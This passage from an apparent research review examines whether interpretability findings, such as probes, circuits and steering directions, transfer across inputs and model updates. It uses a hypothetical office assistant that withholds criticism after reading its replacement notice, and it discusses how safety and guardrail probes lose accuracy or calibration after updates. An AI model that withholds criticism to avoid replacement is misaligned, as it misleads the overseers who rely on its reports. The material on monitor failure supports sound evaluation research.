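| Multiple choice, distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, new wording | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

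Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. A good score on familiar questions can mislead, as the price task shows. The ordinary probe predicted better with dollar signs (0.96 against 0.91), but with lira signs its score fell to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.86.

However, using activations with a causal role does not guarantee good predictions. Value probing used the same causal activations and predicted worse than the model's own confidence on several changes. A fairer test of whether causal role matters is to train the same kind of probe on activations that have a causal role and on activations that don't. Causal activations gave a moderate advantage, with an average AUC of 0.78 over the ten changes, compared with 0.68 for the others.

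Huang and colleagues worked mainly with one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so their finding concerns transfer between inputs within one version. For a new version, they would have to locate the intermediate results again. They also relied on mechanisms that earlier research had at least partly worked out, and nobody has an equally detailed account of what makes a model withhold criticism.

### When one task uses several circuits

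A model may not use the same mechanism throughout a task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measures this by giving each connection e an importance score,

c(e) = E[L(M without e) − L(M)],

where L measures performance and E is the average over a group of questions. Sun ranks all the connections by importance for each group, then calculates the rank correlation between groups. A model is circuit-stable on a task if the average correlation stays above a chosen threshold for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

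Sun tested Gemma-2-2B on addition problems, divided into 64 groups by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. With a threshold of 0.6, the groups formed about five families, including one where the first number was longer and one where the second was. The order of the numbers affected both the circuit and the accuracy, even though it doesn't change the sum. When adding a six-digit and a two-digit number, the model got 70% right if the six-digit number came first and 47% if the two-digit number did.

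The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4, all 64 groups form one family, and near 1, each group is its own family. Some components therefore seem to matter for addition in general, while their relative importance varies with the length of the numbers. Yang and colleagues found something similar when they reworded prompts.

Sun also tested phi-1.5 on logical expressions made of "true", "false" and "not". Parentheses can't change the value of such an expression, but when they were present, the model used significantly different circuits and its performance fell by 40%. Parentheses can change the value of expressions that also contain "and" or "or", so a different circuit may be appropriate for those, and the model's performance on them was steadier. Whether a change of circuit is a bad sign depends on whether the edit should have mattered. Dong and colleagues draw the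 same distinction for behaviour.

These models are small, the tasks are simple, and the link between circuits and accuracy is only a correlation. But a researcher who finds a circuit using short sums can't assume it also explains long ones, even in the same model. Sun notes that different circuits can carry out the same algorithm, so a description of the algorithm's steps may transfer further than a list of the circuit's components.

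### Two explanations of one intervention

Researchers can also find the right location in a model but misunderstand what it represents. Joshi and colleagues argue that every claim about a model's internals should specify the quantity the study estimates (the estimand), the kinds of intervention the claim covers, and the rival explanations the evidence cannot tell apart (the equivalence class). They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

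Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that appears when the office assistant reads a replacement notice. Suppressing the pattern lowers the rate at which the assistant withholds criticism from 25% to 10%. The pattern might represent a threat to the assistant, or it might represent only urgency if every notice in the experiment was urgent and every control message was routine. The invented figures below give the withholding rate each explanation predicts.

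| Situation | Pattern represents a threat | Pattern represents urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent notice (tested) | 25% | 25% |
| Urgent notice, pattern suppressed (tested) | 10% | 10% |
| Routine message (tested) | 10% | 10% |
| Calmly worded notice | 25% | 10% |
| Urgent message about a burst pipe | 10% | 25% |
| Urgent notice, after training that stops the model reacting to urgency | 25% | 10% |

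The experiment correctly estimates the effect of suppressing the pattern on these prompts. Testing new prompts, some with calm notices and some with urgent messages about other things, would separate the two explanations, just as it would in a behavioural experiment. More runs on the same prompts would not.

Patching has a related weakness, because it can show that a component is enough to produce a behaviour without showing that the behaviour depends on it. If a second component can produce the same behaviour, a developer might train away the first and find that the assistant still withholds criticism.

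In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. They based this judgment partly on verbs such as "encodes", which researchers often use loosely, so it does not mean that half the findings are wrong.

Some interpretability researchers reply that a method should be judged by how well it performs on a well-chosen practical task, even if no one can prove what an activation represents. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on the task carries over to the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would work on the task but fail at that goal. The practical standard seems good enough for a monitor that engineers retest after every update, but it is not enough for predicting how an untested version will behave, which is what evaluators want from a causal graph.

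### From one version to the next

Du and colleagues tested whether findings about a model's internals still hold after post-training, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones to get a "truthfulness direction". They then used probes to judge statements from the post-trained model's activations. A probe built from the base model's direction came within four percentage points of the accuracy of one built from the post-trained model's own direction on all six sets of statements. Adding the base model's direction to the post-trained model's activations also changed its verdicts about as effectively as adding its own.

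The refusal direction, by contrast, transferred poorly. Du and colleagues calculated it in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests, but the base model's direction had little effect on refusals in the final model, while the final model's own direction had a large effect. A plausible reason is that developers use post-training to change what a model refuses but have little reason to change how it judges whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true. If so, the mechanisms behind misbehaviour may be among the least likely to transfer, because developers train against misbehaviour in every new version, though two directions are too few to establish this.

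The first stage of post-training may cause much of the change. Heidari and colleagues compared the directions that separate test questions from real users' messages at several stages of Olmo's training. The directions were almost identical across the post-trained stages (cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction). Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one.

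But the angle between two directions is a poor guide to whether a probe will still work. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that directions rotated by 30 to 35 degrees in models trained to imitate a stronger model, while the AUC of the original safety probes changed by only about 0.01. A similarity of 0.83 means an angle of about 34 degrees, so a probe from the larger Olmo base model might have kept working.

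Even a minor update can break a probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models and retested them, unchanged, after twelve kinds of update to the models. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Further training did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the technique. Drops this large were most common for probes that detect personal information (57%) and least common for probes that detect requests a model should refuse (8%). The 8% figure is consistent with Du and colleagues' findings because Duan started from models that had already learned to refuse. In a sample of cases, new probes trained on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, so the model still contained the information in a different form.

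A probe can also lose its calibration after a model update, even if it still ranks prompts about as well as before. Shire and Kim (2026) studied 16 public model updates in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but in the worst case the share of harmless prompts that a probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Rates based on a model's internals can therefore shift between versions, as behavioural rates can.

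Small circuits seem to transfer less well than directions. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studied anchoring, in which a number mentioned in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. For low anchors, a circuit with 5% of the connections in the base model Qwen-7B had a faithfulness of 0.917. Choosing the 5% by their importance in the instruction-tuned version instead reduced faithfulness to 0.291. Circuits for high anchors transferred better, and some of the broader pathways also transferred.

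*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) offers the most direct comparison of internals with behaviour. It followed a version of Olmo 3 7B through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming. The model's recall of information from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%. A probe refitted during training could still read the information with no detectable decline, although a small decline could have been missed. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares six base models with their post-trained versions, similarly concludes that post-training changes how models read out what they represent.

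The internal signal in the Olmo study was steadier than the behaviour, as the optimists had hoped, but it could not have predicted the decline in recall. Likewise, every version of the office assistant might represent the replacement notice in the same way but respond to it differently. In a causal graph, the variable would remain while the strength of its effect on the behaviour changed. Evaluators need to know the strength of that effect, which a probe doesn't measure even if it still detects the variable in every version.

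Interventions test whether a mechanism causes a behaviour, and some of them transfer between models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improved one model's mathematics when added to its activations, and inserted them into related base, instruction-tuned or mathematical models. In most cases the related model improved too. If the next version has a different size, its activations no longer correspond one to one with the old ones. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fitted a map between models of different sizes and used it to transfer probes and interventions. Fitting the map requires activations from both models, so it reduces the work of a new study but does not replace it.

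### Comparing two versions directly

*Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach* (Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues, 2026) proposes explaining the change in behaviour between versions directly. Researchers would first measure a behaviour before and after an update, such as how often a model recommends urgent medical help in an emergency. If the difference exceeds a threshold set in advance, they would apply the same explanation method to both versions, on the same prompts, and compare the explanations. They would also run placebo tests on parts of the model that should not matter.

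Researchers with access to both versions of a model can copy an activation from the old version into the new one and check whether the old behaviour returns. They can also copy an activation from the new version into the old one and check whether the new behaviour appears.

Ciaperoni and colleagues tried part of this on a small Qwen2.5 model that gave harmful medical advice after further training. On 15 prompts, the activations of the original and retrained models were similar in the early layers and differed most in the third-to-last of the 24 layers. Copying the original model's activations into the retrained model at that layer made its answers more like the original's.

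That result is weaker evidence than it seems of where the behaviour changed. An activation copied at layer 22 has been computed by the original model's first 22 layers, and only two retrained layers are left to process it. The answers would probably have become more like the original's even if the important change had happened much earlier. Ciaperoni and colleagues also measured how similar the answers were, not how harmful, and they mention the reverse copy only as a possible further check. Copying smaller parts of the activations, at early and late layers and in both directions, would better test where the behaviour changed.

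They want companies to make such comparisons before releasing major updates for high-stakes uses, and to report the behavioural changes, the causal tests and the remaining uncertainty. For closed commercial models, the company would have to make the comparison itself or give outside evaluators access to the activations of both versions, including the one it is about to retire.
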